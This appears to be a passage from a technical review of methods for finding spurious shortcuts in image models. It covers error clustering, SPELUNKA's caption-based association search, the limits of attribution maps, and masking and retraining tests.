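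This kind of search works only if the held-out data contains exceptions to the shortcut. If every test cow stands on grass, the background rule makes no errors on cows and there is nothing to cluster. Blurred photographs or wrong labels can also cause a cluster of errors. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that existing tests of these methods mainly use simplified spurious correlations, such as those in Waterbirds and CelebA. Recovering a known shortcut is limited evidence that a method will find an unknown one.

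### Searching for unexpected associations

A model used for image search may have no correct labels, so there are no errors to collect. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, instead compare the images that a vision-language model ranks highest for a word with the full set it searched. A captioning model describes every image, and a language model extracts objects and attributes from the captions. The program merges words with the same meaning, then calculates for each item e

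Δ(e) = share of top-ranked images with e − share of all images with e

When the model AIMv2 searched FairFace, a collection of face photographs, for "person", captions mentioning an Asian woman were 18.7 percentage points more common in the top results than in the full set. Captions mentioning smiling were 12.3 points more common, and those mentioning a young girl were 7.3 points less common. The model also favoured smiling faces for the query "good".

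To check whether these associations came from the models rather than from one dataset, the team repeated the "person" search on UTKFace. Across several models, 14 of the 15 associations they could compare had the same direction. However, some were tiny on UTKFace. A CLIP model's preference for shirts fell from 6.1 points to 0.4.

Parent and colleagues prove that mistakes in the captions need not reverse an association. Suppose the captioning model mentions a smile for 60% of smiling faces and for 10% of the others. A true difference of 20 points between the top-ranked images and the full set then appears, on average, as a difference of 10 points in the same direction. The proof assumes that the error rates are the same in the top-ranked images as elsewhere. If half the faces in each set smile, but the captioning model mentions 60% of the smiles in the top-ranked images and 40% in the full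 set, it creates a false difference of 10 points. A captioning model with biases similar to the audited model's could make this error.

The study's main result is that each image's similarity to 16 of the discovered items predicts whether it would rank in the top 5%, with an average AUC of 0.93. This shows that the items describe the ranking well, but not that they are spurious. For example, a bracelet is a legitimate reason for an image to rank highly for "jewelry". The check on Waterbirds is also weak, because it shows that the program extracts words such as "ocean" and "forest" from the captions, but not that it detects their link with the type of bird.

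### When the explanation misses the cue

The main objection to map-based audits comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted artefacts in training images to produce networks that verifiably relied on them, then tested three kinds of explanation: attribution maps, sensitivity to named concepts and rankings of influential training images. All three were ineffective when the user did not know which artefact to look for, especially when the artefact was not visible, as with a blurred background. Attribution maps could also suggest that a network relied on an artefact when it did not.

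A map shows which pixels a network relies on, but not which property of them it uses. If the map highlights a cow, the network could be using the cow's shape, its colour or the compression of the image. The traces in the camera study are even harder to find with a map, because they cover the whole picture. Clustering heatmaps also failed for gender in Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective after all, and proposes a common scale for comparing different kinds. Its test uses networks that rely on a spurious feature and networks that don't, so it can detect a difference that a person looking at a single map would miss. But someone auditing one network has no shortcut-free copy to compare it with. OSCAR supplies an approximate one, but only for an attribute the auditor has already named.

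SPELUNKA avoids maps but can also miss shortcuts such as JPEG quality, which captions rarely mention. Stojnić and colleagues could measure the camera shortcut because they already suspected it and had labels for the camera settings. Cameras often store these settings in the image file, so a developer can check whether they correlate with the class labels before training a model.

### From a suspicion to a demonstration

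A suspicious map, cluster or association only suggests a hypothesis about what the network uses. To test it, an auditor has to change the suspected feature, leave the rest of the image alone and see whether the predictions change. To test for compression, the auditor can save the same photographs at different JPEG settings. If the network relies on compression, its errors at each setting should shift towards the class that had that setting in training. If accuracy drops without this shift, the change may have damaged the images in some other way.

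The test also needs a control, such as masking random regions. Achara, Manickam and colleagues masked an eighth of each chest X-ray, choosing the regions that their group maps linked most strongly to the patient's sex. This shrank a ResNet-50's accuracy gap between its best and worst groups by 5.9 points, but masking random regions shrank it by 5.7. On Waterbirds, masking the suspect regions slightly widened the gap. Achara and colleagues call these tests "not conclusive", partly because a masked image is unlike anything in the training data.

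Some features, such as the signs of sex in an X-ray, are too spread out to edit cleanly. For these, a developer can train several networks on datasets of the same size, varying only how strongly the feature correlates with the label. Zech and colleagues did this with the hospital and pneumonia, and Stojnić and colleagues did it with JPEG settings. If a stronger correlation in training leads to worse performance on images without that correlation, the correlation is the cause. Retraining shows what a network of that type learns from the data, but it doesn't test the particular network the developer intends to use, as editing images does.
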